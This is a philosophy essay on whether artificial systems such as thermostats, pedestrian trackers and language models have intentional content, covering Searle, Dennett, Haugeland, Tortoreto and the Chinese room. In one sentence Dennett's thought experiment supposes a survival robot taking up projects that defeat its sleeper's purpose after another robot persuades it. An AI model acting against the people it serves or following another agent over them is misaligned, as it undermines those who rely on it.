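# Can systems without perception or experience represent the world? Intentional content in artificial agents

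## What it means for something to be about the world

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that Paris is in France is about Paris, and the sentence "it is raining" is about the weather. Philosophers usually apply the word to minds first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. But people also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, that a car sees a pedestrian, or that a chatbot believes Paris is in France. Such talk may be literally true, or it may be as-if attribution, a convenient way of speaking that nobody means literally. Philosophers disagree about which it is, most sharply when the machine has no experience (there is nothing it is like to be it) and perhaps no perception either.

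Intentionality means being about, or directed at, something. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the underlying picture is of a mind aimed at an object as a bow is aimed at a target. Believing that a train leaves at eight is as much an intentional state as intending to catch it. The modern discussion starts with a book that the philosopher Franz Brentano published in 1874. In an appendix to its 1911 edition, he remarked that intentionality is an odd sort of relation because its object need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both exist, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not. Brentano also held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. If he was right, no merely physical mechanism could be about anything. Much of the work since then has tried to show how a physical thing, starting with the brain, could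 be about something.

### Content, accuracy conditions and vehicles

The content of a state or sign is how it represents the world as being, which can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares content in this sense to the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey, as opposed to the physical contents of a bucket. If the morning paper forecasts rain by noon, the content of the forecast is that it will rain by noon.

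A content's accuracy conditions are how the world would have to be for that content to be correct. For beliefs and statements, accuracy is truth. The forecast's accuracy condition is that rain falls by noon. Perceptual experiences seem to have accuracy conditions too. Suppose someone doesn't realise she is looking into a mirror and seems to see a red fish straight ahead, when the fish is behind her. Her experience would be accurate only if there were a red fish in front of her, so it is inaccurate.

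Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, whose purpose is to get something done. A command such as "Shut the door" can't be false, even if someone ought not to obey it. Most of the argument about machines concerns indicative content, but imperative content matters for simple control devices, where it can be hard to tell a report from an order.

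A vehicle is the physical item that carries a content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the written sentence "roses are red", a set of ink marks on paper that is about flowers and their colour. The marks may be black even though the sentence describes roses as red. The philosopher Susan Hurley warned against confusing the properties of a vehicle with those that figure in its content. This mistake is harder to avoid when the vehicle is a pattern of neural firing or a vector of activations, which is a list of the numbers that units in an artificial neural network produce.

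A similar confusion between vehicle and content occurs in AI research. A philosopher's forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "feature" both for something in the network, such as a unit that detects curves, and for something in the picture, such as a curve. Finding the vehicle isn't enough to identify the content. A researcher might know exactly which units matter when an image classifier outputs "dog" and still not know whether those units represent dogs or just fluffy-looking things.

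### Why the possibility of error matters

In a climate with ordinary seasons, a tree adds about one ring a year, so the number of rings in a stump varies with the age of the tree. Anyone who knows this can count twelve rings and infer that the tree lived twelve years. But if a tree lived thirteen years and one season was so harsh that it grew no ring, its stump also has twelve rings. Someone who counts them and concludes that the tree lived twelve years is mistaken. The error is in the inference and not in the rings, which are just the result of how the tree grew over those thirteen seasons.

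Unlike the rings, a map has accuracy conditions, which the world must meet for the map to be right. If a town map shows a bridge that a flood has since carried away, the town no longer meets those conditions, and the map is wrong whether or not anybody has relied on it yet.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, made a similar distinction between two senses of the verb "mean". One cannot say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because if the spots really meant measles, he had measles. Grice contrasted this with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rings them when it is half empty. The first sort of meaning is now called natural meaning. Sentences and thoughts can be false, but natural meaning cannot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* stresses.

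Fred Dretske, who built a theory of content out of the notion of information, put the same point in terms of probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports his definition, a state R indicates a condition C only if C in fact obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one:

P(C | R) = 1

It follows that nothing can misindicate. R either indicates C, in which case C is so, or it doesn't indicate C at all. There is also a weaker definition, which Martínez gives, on which R indicates C if R merely makes C more likely:

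P(C | R) > P(C)

If R only makes C more likely, R can occur without C, but that isn't enough to make R an error. A dark cloud makes rain more likely, and the cloud isn't wrong on days when no rain comes. R can be an error only if C was in some sense supposed to be the case when R occurred, and a probability alone doesn't establish that.

This is why philosophers often treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation, and why "representation" here means a state that has accuracy conditions and so can be wrong as well as absent. Accuracy conditions also help explain behaviour. Shea describes cells in a rat's hippocampus whose firing represents the rat's location, which helps the rat find its way to food. If the firing misrepresents the location, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and goes hungry, so the accuracy of the representation explains whether the rat succeeds.

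The test is easy to misapply, though. Someone may see a neighbour's car in the driveway and wrongly conclude that the neighbour is at home, but the parked car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Similarly, if an engineer draws a false conclusion from a sensor reading, that doesn't show that the sensor represented anything. The test also doesn't show where content comes from. The map can be wrong only because people draw and read maps in a certain way, so its content is derived. Content is original if a state has it without anyone interpreting or using that state. A machine whose outputs can be false might have only derived content, as the map does.

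### Four questions in the word "sees"

When a passenger says that the car sees the pedestrian, she may be making any of four claims, or several at once.

She may mean that the car carries information about the pedestrian, in the sense that something inside it reliably varies with whether a person is in the road. Smoke carries information about fire in the same sense, so this is a weak requirement.

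She may mean that the car represents the pedestrian, meaning that some state of the car has accuracy conditions and would be wrong if the road were empty. Martínez separates the question of whether a state is a representation at all from the question of what its content is. One could be sure that the car represents something but unsure whether the content is *a person is ahead* or only *an upright moving shape is ahead*. Many philosophers consider the two questions fairly independent, but Shea thinks a theory of content has to answer them together.

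Or she may mean that the car perceives. Roughly, this means that it represents things in its surroundings through its senses, rather than merely responding to the stimulation of its sensors, which the philosopher Tyler Burge calls information registration. Finally, she may mean that the car experiences the pedestrian, in the sense of being phenomenally conscious. There is something it is like to see a red coat crossing the road, and the question is whether there is anything it is like for the car.

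Answering one of these questions does not by itself settle the others. Tree rings carry information about age without representing it. A person can represent what she has never perceived. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, and her belief is about Jospin even though she has never seen him in person. Shea argues that representation also occurs without consciousness. Someone walking down a busy street constantly adjusts her gait to the path and the people around her. She does this through internal states that are about the path and the people, and much of this happens outside her awareness.

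Some philosophers hold that experience, or at least its sensory part, does not represent the world. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that the sensory part of an experience is a raw feel that doesn't purport to represent anything, and that judgement does the representing. More recently, Charles Travis has argued that experience only presents us with our surroundings, and that the question of accuracy arises when we take those surroundings to be one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as minority positions, but they imply that even a machine with experience would not automatically have states that could be right or wrong.

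Some theories do connect the four. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that all perception characterises its objects as being some way, so whatever perceives also represents. He nonetheless distinguishes perception from phenomenal consciousness. The phenomenal intentionality theory is more ambitious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes it as the view that some intentionality consists in experience and that all the rest at least partly derives from it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who defend the theory, call the opposing view separatism, on which consciousness and intentionality are wholly distinct. If the phenomenal intentionality theory is true, whether a machine has experience bears heavily on whether it has any content of its own. But the theory is substantive and needs an argument, and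 anyone who concludes that a machine's states are about nothing simply because it has no experience has assumed it. Concluding that a machine sees pedestrians because it reacts to them likewise assumes that reacting is enough for seeing.

### Four test cases

The simplest of the four is a thermostat. An old-fashioned one contains a strip of two bonded metals that bends with the temperature because one metal expands more than the other as it warms. When the room cools below the setting, the strip closes an electrical contact and the boiler starts. The bend in the strip carries information about temperature. If somebody holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, the contact opens and the boiler stops. One could say that the thermostat misrepresented the room as warm. One could equally say that the strip responded correctly to its own temperature and failed only to serve the householder's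 purposes. It is also unclear whether closing the contact would be a report (*it is cold*), an order (*heat the room*), or both. Martínez gives the standard name for representations that are both, Ruth Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu".

The next example is a camera system that tracks pedestrians. In a common design, a neural network draws a box around each region of a video frame that is likely to contain a person and gives each box a confidence score. A second program links boxes from frame to frame, gives each chain of boxes an identity number, and estimates where the next box will be. When a woman walks behind a parked van, the program can keep predicting her position for a while and resume the same track when she comes out. The system's failures look much more like mistakes than the thermostat's do. It may draw a box around a life-size figure on an advertisement, or swap two people's identity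 numbers when they cross paths. Unlike the thermostat, it also raises the question of whether the woman's identity number refers to her in particular or only labels a series of boxes.

The third case is a language model trained only on text. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic that change each token's vector based on the tokens before it. Training starts with random settings and a vast body of text. At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the settings to reduce −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens), which is large when the model gave that token a low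 probability. To produce text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. After this initial training, developers usually have people or automated checks score the model's answers, and train it further to make high-scoring answers more likely. This further training is a large part of what turns a text predictor into a chatbot that answers questions.

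Such a model can produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", which readers will rightly take to be true. It is disputed whether anything in the model, such as its vectors, is about Paris apart from what readers make of its output. The model has no sensors, and its only connection to Paris is through what people wrote. Ava is in a somewhat similar position with Jospin, so a lack of perceptual contact with the thing itself can't be the whole objection. But Ava has seen plenty of other people, whereas the model has never perceived anything.

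The last case is a model that also takes images or controls a robot. A typical design cuts an image into patches and converts each patch into a vector, which the network processes alongside the vectors for text. In some robot versions, the output tokens stand for movements of an arm or a gripper, and a camera photographs the result. Many current chatbots accept images, so the text-only case serves partly to isolate what text alone can do. Comparing the two cases helps to locate the disagreement. A camera and an arm should go some way towards fixing the text-only model if it falls short because it has no causal contact with the things it produces sentences about, but it is hard to see why a camera would help if what the model lacks is experience.

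## Original and derived content

A camera and an arm would give a language model causal contact with the world, but they wouldn't answer the older objection that people made the model. If a machine's states get their content the way a town map does, that content comes from the people who build and use the machine, however well the machine navigates.

The philosopher John Searle gave this objection its best-known form. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, quotes the three remarks about thirst that Searle used to draw his distinctions. In the first, a man who has had nothing to drink all day says that he is thirsty. If he is telling the truth, he has a desire for water, and Searle called the aboutness of such a state intrinsic intentionality. In the second, the man says that his lawn is thirsty because he hasn't watered it for a week. The lawn doesn't want anything, and the remark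 figuratively describes its capacity to absorb water. Searle called this as-if intentionality and didn't count it as intentionality. In the third, the man says that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The sentence literally has this meaning, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

It's easy to confuse derived content with as-if attribution when talking about machines. The words "8.04 delayed" on a departure board literally mean that the train is late, and their content is derived. A passenger who complains that the board hates her is making an as-if attribution. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle held that the derived intentionality of language rests on the more biologically basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

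Addison Ellis, in a short introduction to intentionality, describes how something can acquire derived content. Suppose the natural markings on a slab of rock happen to match the layout of a town. The slab doesn't represent the town. But if someone makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who plans to visit, the markings represent the town, because the person who made it intends them to.

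The argument about machines then goes as follows:

1. Artefacts mean only what their makers and users take them to mean.
2. Computers are artefacts.
3. So the states of computers have no content of their own.

Daniel Dennett, Searle's chief opponent on this question, explains the appeal of the argument with an encyclopedia. The encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for other people to use. If someone puts its text into a computer that answers typed questions, the result is still a tool, even if a naive user thinks she is talking to somebody. A chess program has something like its own goal of winning, but its programmers gave it that goal. Dennett considers this a persuasive theme and not really an argument that no amount of further engineering would make a difference. He has a point, because the first premise, though plainly true of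 encyclopedias, has to be true of every artefact. If biologists assembled a living mouse from chemicals, it would be an artefact, but few people would conclude that its fear of cats was about cats only because the biologists took it to be.

Searle had a separate argument about computers, published in 1980 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. This argument relies on the premise that programs operate on the form of symbols and not on their meaning. The argument from artefacts doesn't use that premise.

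### Three things "original" can mean

The terms "original" and "derived" are ambiguous, which is part of the difficulty. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, discusses the ambiguity of "derived intentionality" and treats causal derivation separately from conceptual dependence. At least three readings of "original" matter for machines.

On one reading, content is original if it doesn't depend on anyone's present interpretation. Even a book might then have original content. Nobody alive can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but the scholars who study it assume that the tablets already have a meaning. If a book can keep its content without a living interpreter, this reading is too weak for Searle's purposes, since people had to give the book its content in the past. A thermostat goes on switching the boiler in an empty house, but if a candle heats its metal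 strip, the obvious reason to call it mistaken is that the householder wanted it to respond to the temperature of the room. A neural network that helps to control a car's brakes is different because it has internal states that nobody interprets, and its engineers may not know which of them matter. If those states have accuracy conditions, this can't be because somebody reads them in a certain way. But the word "person" on the car's display means what it does because English speakers use it that way.

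Or content might be original if no designer helped to cause it. The book and the thermostat fail this test. The trained network fails it too, though less directly, because its developers chose the architecture, the data and the training target, and the training procedure then set the numbers. But the test is strange, because one can cause someone to have a contentful state without being the source of its content. A teacher who drills her class on capital cities intentionally causes her pupils to believe that Paris is the capital of France, yet the belief is the pupils' own and would still be about Paris if she forgot about them.

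On the strictest reading, which takes Searle's word "intrinsic" literally, content is original only if it depends on nothing outside the system. The book fails this test because the same ink marks could have been words of another language. The thermostat fails because an electrician could fit its metal strip in a fire alarm, where the same bend would warn of fire. A pedestrian tracker's activations would probably fail too, since a factory could use the same network to sort mannequins. But people may also fail. Tyler Burge and Hilary Putnam both argued that what someone's thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings. Suppose a distant planet has animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. Someone who grew up there might be exactly like someone on Earth from the skin inwards, but her thoughts would be about those animals and not about horses. Anyone who accepts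 this can't use the strict reading to separate people from machines.

The argument from artefacts works only if human thoughts have original content in a sense that machine states don't. Machines, unlike humans, have designers, but that isn't enough to show that their content is borrowed. Their content would be borrowed if it depended on interpretation, but it's far from clear that the content of a network's internal states does.

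### The regress

Searle's side has a good argument that some content must be underived. Suppose that a road sign is about a nearby school because drivers interpret it that way. Their interpretation is itself a state with content, since it is about the sign and the school. If that content also came from an interpretation, there would have to be a further state with content, which would need a source for its content too. The chain might go on forever, or it might run in a circle, in which case each state would get its content from others that had none of their own. Otherwise, it ends with a state that has content without anyone interpreting it.

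The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the contrast between original and derivative intentionality. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he said that asking how there can be original intentionality amounts to asking how there can be any intentionality at all.

The regress argument doesn't show that only minds have underived content, let alone only conscious minds. It also doesn't settle what gives the states at the end of the chain their content. This could be a process that interprets nothing, and Dennett thinks it is.

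### The vending machine and the robot

Dennett's reply to Searle in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" starts with a drinks machine in the United States. The machine has a device that accepts quarters, which Dennett calls a two-bitser. The device goes into a certain physical state, called Q, when someone inserts either a quarter or a metal slug of the right kind. People say that the slug has fooled the machine, but nothing in the device itself makes it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector. Accepting the slug counts as an error only because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

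Suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. If the holder of the local drinks franchise picks the machine because it can detect balboas, then the state that used to mean "US quarter here now" means "quarter-balboa here now", even though no part of the device has changed. US quarters now count as slugs, as balboas did before. If the machine got to Panama by mistake, Dennett says, its first acceptance of a balboa would mean nothing, though people might soon notice that it was useful and start using it to detect balboas. He doesn't think there is any deeper fact about what the state really means.

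Searle could accept all of this, since the two-bitser is an artefact. So could Burge, Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Saul Kripke, whom Dennett puts on Searle's side. But Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose someone took a man from Earth to the planet of horse lookalikes, and he saw one through a window. Dennett's opponents would insist that, unless the journey had left him too confused to believe either, he either wrongly believed he was seeing a horse or rightly believed he was seeing the other animal. They think there must be a fact about which he believed, even if nobody can discover it, but Dennett denies that there has to be one.

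He supports this with a second thought experiment. Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. She can't count on her descendants to look after the capsule. She could put it in a fixed installation, but somebody might build a motorway there. So she has the capsule built into a giant robot that can find energy and move out of danger. Because she'll be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have had the same idea, so it has to compete with their robots for supplies and form alliances with them. It also has to monitor its own states, and it can report on what they mean. It might take up projects that defeat her purpose, perhaps because another robot has persuaded it to.

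On the view that artefacts have only derived content, the robot's states are about things only because of its role as the sleeper's protector. Dennett then points out that a similar account from biology applies to human beings. Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't act quickly or intelligently on their own behalf, and natural selection has produced bodies and brains that help preserve them. People can ignore the interests of their genes, just as the robot can neglect the sleeper. So if being designed to serve the sleeper's ends makes the robot's content derived, having evolved to serve the ends of genes should make human content derived as well.

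Dennett himself raises the obvious difficulty that genes don't literally have purposes, so literal content would seem to have to derive from something metaphorical. He answers that natural selection favours features for reasons without representing those reasons, as when it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the noise they make. He thinks the regress ends in this blind process, which represents nothing. He also accepts two consequences that many people find hard to believe: people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, and where several interpretations fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is right.

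### What Searle's defenders can say

Searle replied to Dennett that denying the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality leads to absurdity. Everything follows laws of nature, so one can describe anything as if it were obeying a rule or carrying out a project, and everything in the universe would turn out to be mental. Jafarov thinks this is unfair because Dennett had already dealt with the problem. Physics adequately explains why a lectern stays still, so we have no reason to credit it with a belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there. Searle's objection also concerns as-if attribution, whereas the survival robot is mainly a challenge to the idea that all artefacts have merely derived content.

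Jafarov nonetheless defends Searle, arguing that Dennett conflates two kinds of derivation. Minds derive from genes through evolution, which is a biological relation. Sentences derive their meaning from the speakers who use them to express something, which is a semantic relation. People assign tasks to artefacts in much the same way, and then interpret what the artefacts do as deciding or intending to fulfil those tasks. So human intentionality might derive biologically from genes without being derived in Searle's sense.

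This seems right as far as it goes. It counts against Dennett's claim that human intentionality is derived in the same way as that of books and maps, because genes never took anyone's thoughts to mean anything. But it also weakens the argument from artefacts. If causing a state is different from giving it a meaning, engineers didn't necessarily give the robot's states their meaning by building it. Suppose that in 2300 the robot goes into a state that keeps it away from a flooded valley. Its builders died long ago, never heard of the valley and couldn't have predicted which internal states the robot would develop. They did assign the robot the task of protecting the sleeper, but Searle's side would still need to explain how assigning a task to the whole machine fixes the content of that particular state.

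A defender of Searle might instead point out, as Dennett concedes, that engineers have purposes in mind and natural selection doesn't. Perhaps content can be derived only from a being with intentions, so that the robot's content is derived and human content isn't. But this answer implies that two robots with identical parts could differ in whether their states had original content, simply because engineers planned one and a freak accident assembled the other.

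Dretske agreed with Searle about the computers of the 1980s, but he told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have it from the moment of its creation. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period, when it can be in error. He thought any such line would be arbitrary. In today's neural networks the line is often less arbitrary than he supposed, because developers stop training at a definite point and then leave the network's settings alone. But developers also choose what the training rewards, so someone sympathetic to Searle can still say that the developers assigned the network its function.

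### Caring about getting things right

Haugeland's account of original content depends more on how a system deals with the possibility of being wrong than on where the system came from. He argued that if nothing could count as getting things wrong, it would be meaningless to say that anything got them right. So he asked how the difference between being right and being wrong about things could depend on the things themselves.

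Haugeland illustrated his answer with science. Scientists do experiments that produce results, and their theories rule out some of the results they could conceivably get, so a measurement can conflict with a theory. But the conflict makes a difference only if somebody cares about it. A person who shrugged when her measurements contradicted her theory wouldn't be a scientist, because she wouldn't be holding her claims to any standard. Haugeland called this concern "giving a damn" and counted it as the ordinary kind of responsibility. A more demanding kind arises when scientists can't resolve a conflict even after great effort and have to face the possibility of giving up the whole framework they have been working in. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the original intentionality distinctive of human beings requires this too, at least sometimes and in some people. The interview refers to a paper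 in which he had set out the position, evidently *Authentic intentionality* (2002).

He was confident that computational machines can't take such responsibility. People can choose whether to follow a rule they are given, he said, but a computer can't refuse to execute whichever of its programs has the highest priority. He considered the reply that a person who disobeys a rule out of love or conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile". That isn't much of an argument. Neurons can't depart from the laws of chemistry either, yet people still take responsibility. Taking responsibility depends on whether the whole system can hold itself to a standard.

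It's hard to say what would settle whether a machine cares about error. A program that writes code, unlike a thermostat, can run tests on its work, find a conflict and keep revising until the tests pass. If caring about error is just detecting conflicts and working to remove them, the program cares in a rudimentary way. If caring also requires that something matter to the system, the question is partly about experience. Haugeland also limited his condition to the kind of original intentionality that, as far as anyone knows, only humans have. A rat has no theories to revise, but the cells that represent its location may still misrepresent it.

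### Answerability and language models

Tortoreto (2026) argues in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* that language models have more than the static derived content of words on a page, because they produce new text that suits its context. But on this account they fall short of original intentionality because they lack the normative standing that philosophers call being in the space of reasons. Others can ask a subject with this standing to justify her claims and can hold her to them. Tortoreto holds that this standing, rather than consciousness, introspection or biology, separates original from derived intentionality.

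Tortoreto compares language models with implicit human beliefs to isolate what the models lack. Both have vehicles that are distributed across many units, result from statistical learning and are hard to inspect. But a person is answerable for her beliefs and a model isn't, a difference Tortoreto calls the answerability gap. If a clerk wrongly tells a traveller that the last train leaves at ten, he can reasonably complain to her, and she owes him a correction or an excuse. A chatbot that makes the same mistake may well output an apology, but the traveller would take any serious complaint to the company that runs it. Tortoreto uses the term "semantic parasitism" for models' dependence on meaning that they don't own. On this account, further training on people's ratings of a model's answers only calibrates the model to norms that reside elsewhere. This dependence is compatible with the view,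 defended in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, that a model's sentences can have meaning and truth-value.

The answerability gap is plausible as a claim about who can make a commitment, but whether it holds as a claim about content depends on what "original" means. Tortoreto defines original intentionality in terms of owning a normative status, so by that definition an unanswerable system doesn't have it. But many philosophers think that infants and rats, which aren't answerable for anything, have states that represent the world without anyone having to interpret them. If so, a language model might also have such states without being answerable for its outputs.

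Tortoreto defends the account against several kinds of critics. Those who follow Searle will say that consciousness or biology, not answerability, makes the difference. Anthropomorphists think the models already have more than derived content. Deflationary critics think the supposed gap is less deep than it looks. One version of their objection, from Dennett's side, has some force here, because being answerable seems to depend partly on how other people treat one. If people began to hold chatbots to their word, and the chatbots tracked their commitments and kept them, it isn't obvious what more they would need. The other version draws on John McDowell, who thinks that people come to respond to reasons through their upbringing in a language and culture. Such a critic could doubt that an account of who "owns" a normative status adds anything to that.

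Tortoreto describes the gap as architectural rather than metaphysical, so a system with a fundamentally different architecture could in principle enter the space of reasons. This conclusion is much weaker than that of the argument from artefacts, which would rule out that system too, since people would presumably have built it.

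## The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against the claim that a computer could understand a story just by running the right program. His argument doesn't depend on a machine's origin, so if it is sound, it applies as much to a computer that formed by accident as to one that engineers built.

### Hamburgers and squiggles

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people who hear this story will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that detail isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained scripts, his term for stored descriptions of what usually happens in places such as restaurants.

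Some people in AI concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how humans understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank wrote in 1978 that his program SAM understood stories, but he meant only that it could produce a causal chain representing what took place in each story. By 2015 he thought that no computer could understand what anyone told it.

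Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese and seeing its characters as meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and handing certain characters back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the characters he hands back answers. In time the rules and his skill at following them improve so much that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories in English and answers questions about them in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, even though he knows what the English stories are about and doesn't know that any of the Chinese writing is a story.

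The thought experiment relies on the fact that a person can carry out by hand any step a computer carries out. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a person who produces good chess moves by following written instructions, without needing to know how to play. Searle added the question of what the person following the instructions would understand.

### Two arguments

Searle's critics often run together two arguments. The narrow one is about the man in the room, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

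1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" matters because a native speaker of Chinese could also follow the rules and understand the stories, but her understanding would not come from the rules. Strong AI makes a claim about anything that runs the program, so a single counterexample would refute it.

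Searle presented the wide argument in 1984, and it doesn't mention a room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Syntax here means the forms of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. A logician can specify which strings of letters and arrows are allowed, and which can be derived from which, without deciding what the letters stand for. The thought experiment is meant to support the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, since the man has all the rules for the characters but doesn't know what they mean.

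The two arguments also have different conclusions. The narrow one is about understanding a language, which is a demanding achievement. Even if nothing in the room understood Chinese, some of the room's internal states might have simpler content, as a rat's location cells may. Van Gulick (1998), in *Chinese room argument*, describes the target more broadly, as the view that running a program is sufficient for having mental states with content. Only the wide argument bears directly on this view.

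### Who would understand?

Most critics of the narrow argument accept that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese. Those who give the systems reply say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of characters, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Ned Block, Dennett and Haugeland all defended versions of this reply. If they are right, strong AI doesn't imply that Searle would understand Chinese, just as a theory of the brain doesn't imply that each neuron would.

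Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He also thought the systems reply implied that his stomach understands things, since at some level of description it takes in information, processes it and produces an output.

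But memorising the rules helps Searle's argument only if a person must understand whatever a part of him understands, which the philosopher Jack Copeland denied. Parts of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, although the cricketer couldn't solve them himself. In the same way, something in Searle's head might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone agrees Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding are met.

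Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in one head. He answered that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This isn't convincing, because it describes what Searle himself knows about the characters, which his critics don't dispute. His better response was to ask why anyone should believe that the second understander exists. The only evidence for it is that the Chinese answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

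The related virtual mind reply is that running the program creates a new mind, distinct from both Searle and the room. The philosopher David Cole developed it in detail. He noticed that Searle described little of the conversation, and supposed that the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be Searle's, since his own memories and opinions play no part in producing them. Cole then supposed that the program can also answer questions in Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers might express quite different memories and beliefs, and each answerer might deny knowing the other's language. Since one mind can't have both sets of traits, Cole concluded that there would be two minds, neither of them Searle's.

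Cole's example supports the conditional claim that if the program creates any understanding, the one who understands isn't Searle. It doesn't show that the program creates any. A novelist can write two characters who each deny knowing the other's language without creating two minds. The physicist Roger Penrose thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could exist alongside the people carrying out the steps without affecting their consciousness, but his objection, too, is mainly a report of what he finds implausible. The conditional claim is enough to weaken the narrow argument, which infers from Searle's ignorance of Chinese that there is no understanding at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Maudlin thought that Searle never adequately answered this objection.

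### Cameras, water pipes and other people

Other critics concede that nothing in the room understands Chinese but think a different machine could. The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, and the robot could learn in a similar way.

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the claim that thinking is only a matter of manipulating symbols, since the reply adds causal relations with the world. He also denied that the robot would understand anything. Suppose that, unknown to him, some of the characters he receives come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs. He is still just matching shapes, and the camera has only given him more of them to match.

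The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle had ruled out only one odd causal route between the world and the symbols, which runs through a man with a rule book. Another route might still give the symbols meaning, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right one was. Searle's answer also relies on what the man inside the robot can tell about the symbols. A person's visual states are about what is in front of her even though no part of her visual cortex can tell that its inputs come from the eyes. If hamburgers reliably cause a certain state in the robot and that state guides its hand towards them, several causal theories of content imply that the state could be about hamburgers even if the man doesn't know it.

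The brain simulator reply instead changes the program to one that simulates every neuron that fires in a native speaker's brain as the speaker answers questions about a Chinese story. Searle thought this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes would reproduce the formal structure of the brain's activity without the brain's power to cause intentional states.

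Unlike the original, this example relies mainly on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. The man's ignorance matters little, since he is only turning taps. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged that intuition by imagining that surgeons gradually replace someone's neurons with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would go on speaking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, she would at some point stop meaning anything by what she said. Searle could accept this, but he would then have to explain when her words would lose their meaning and why she would never complain about it.

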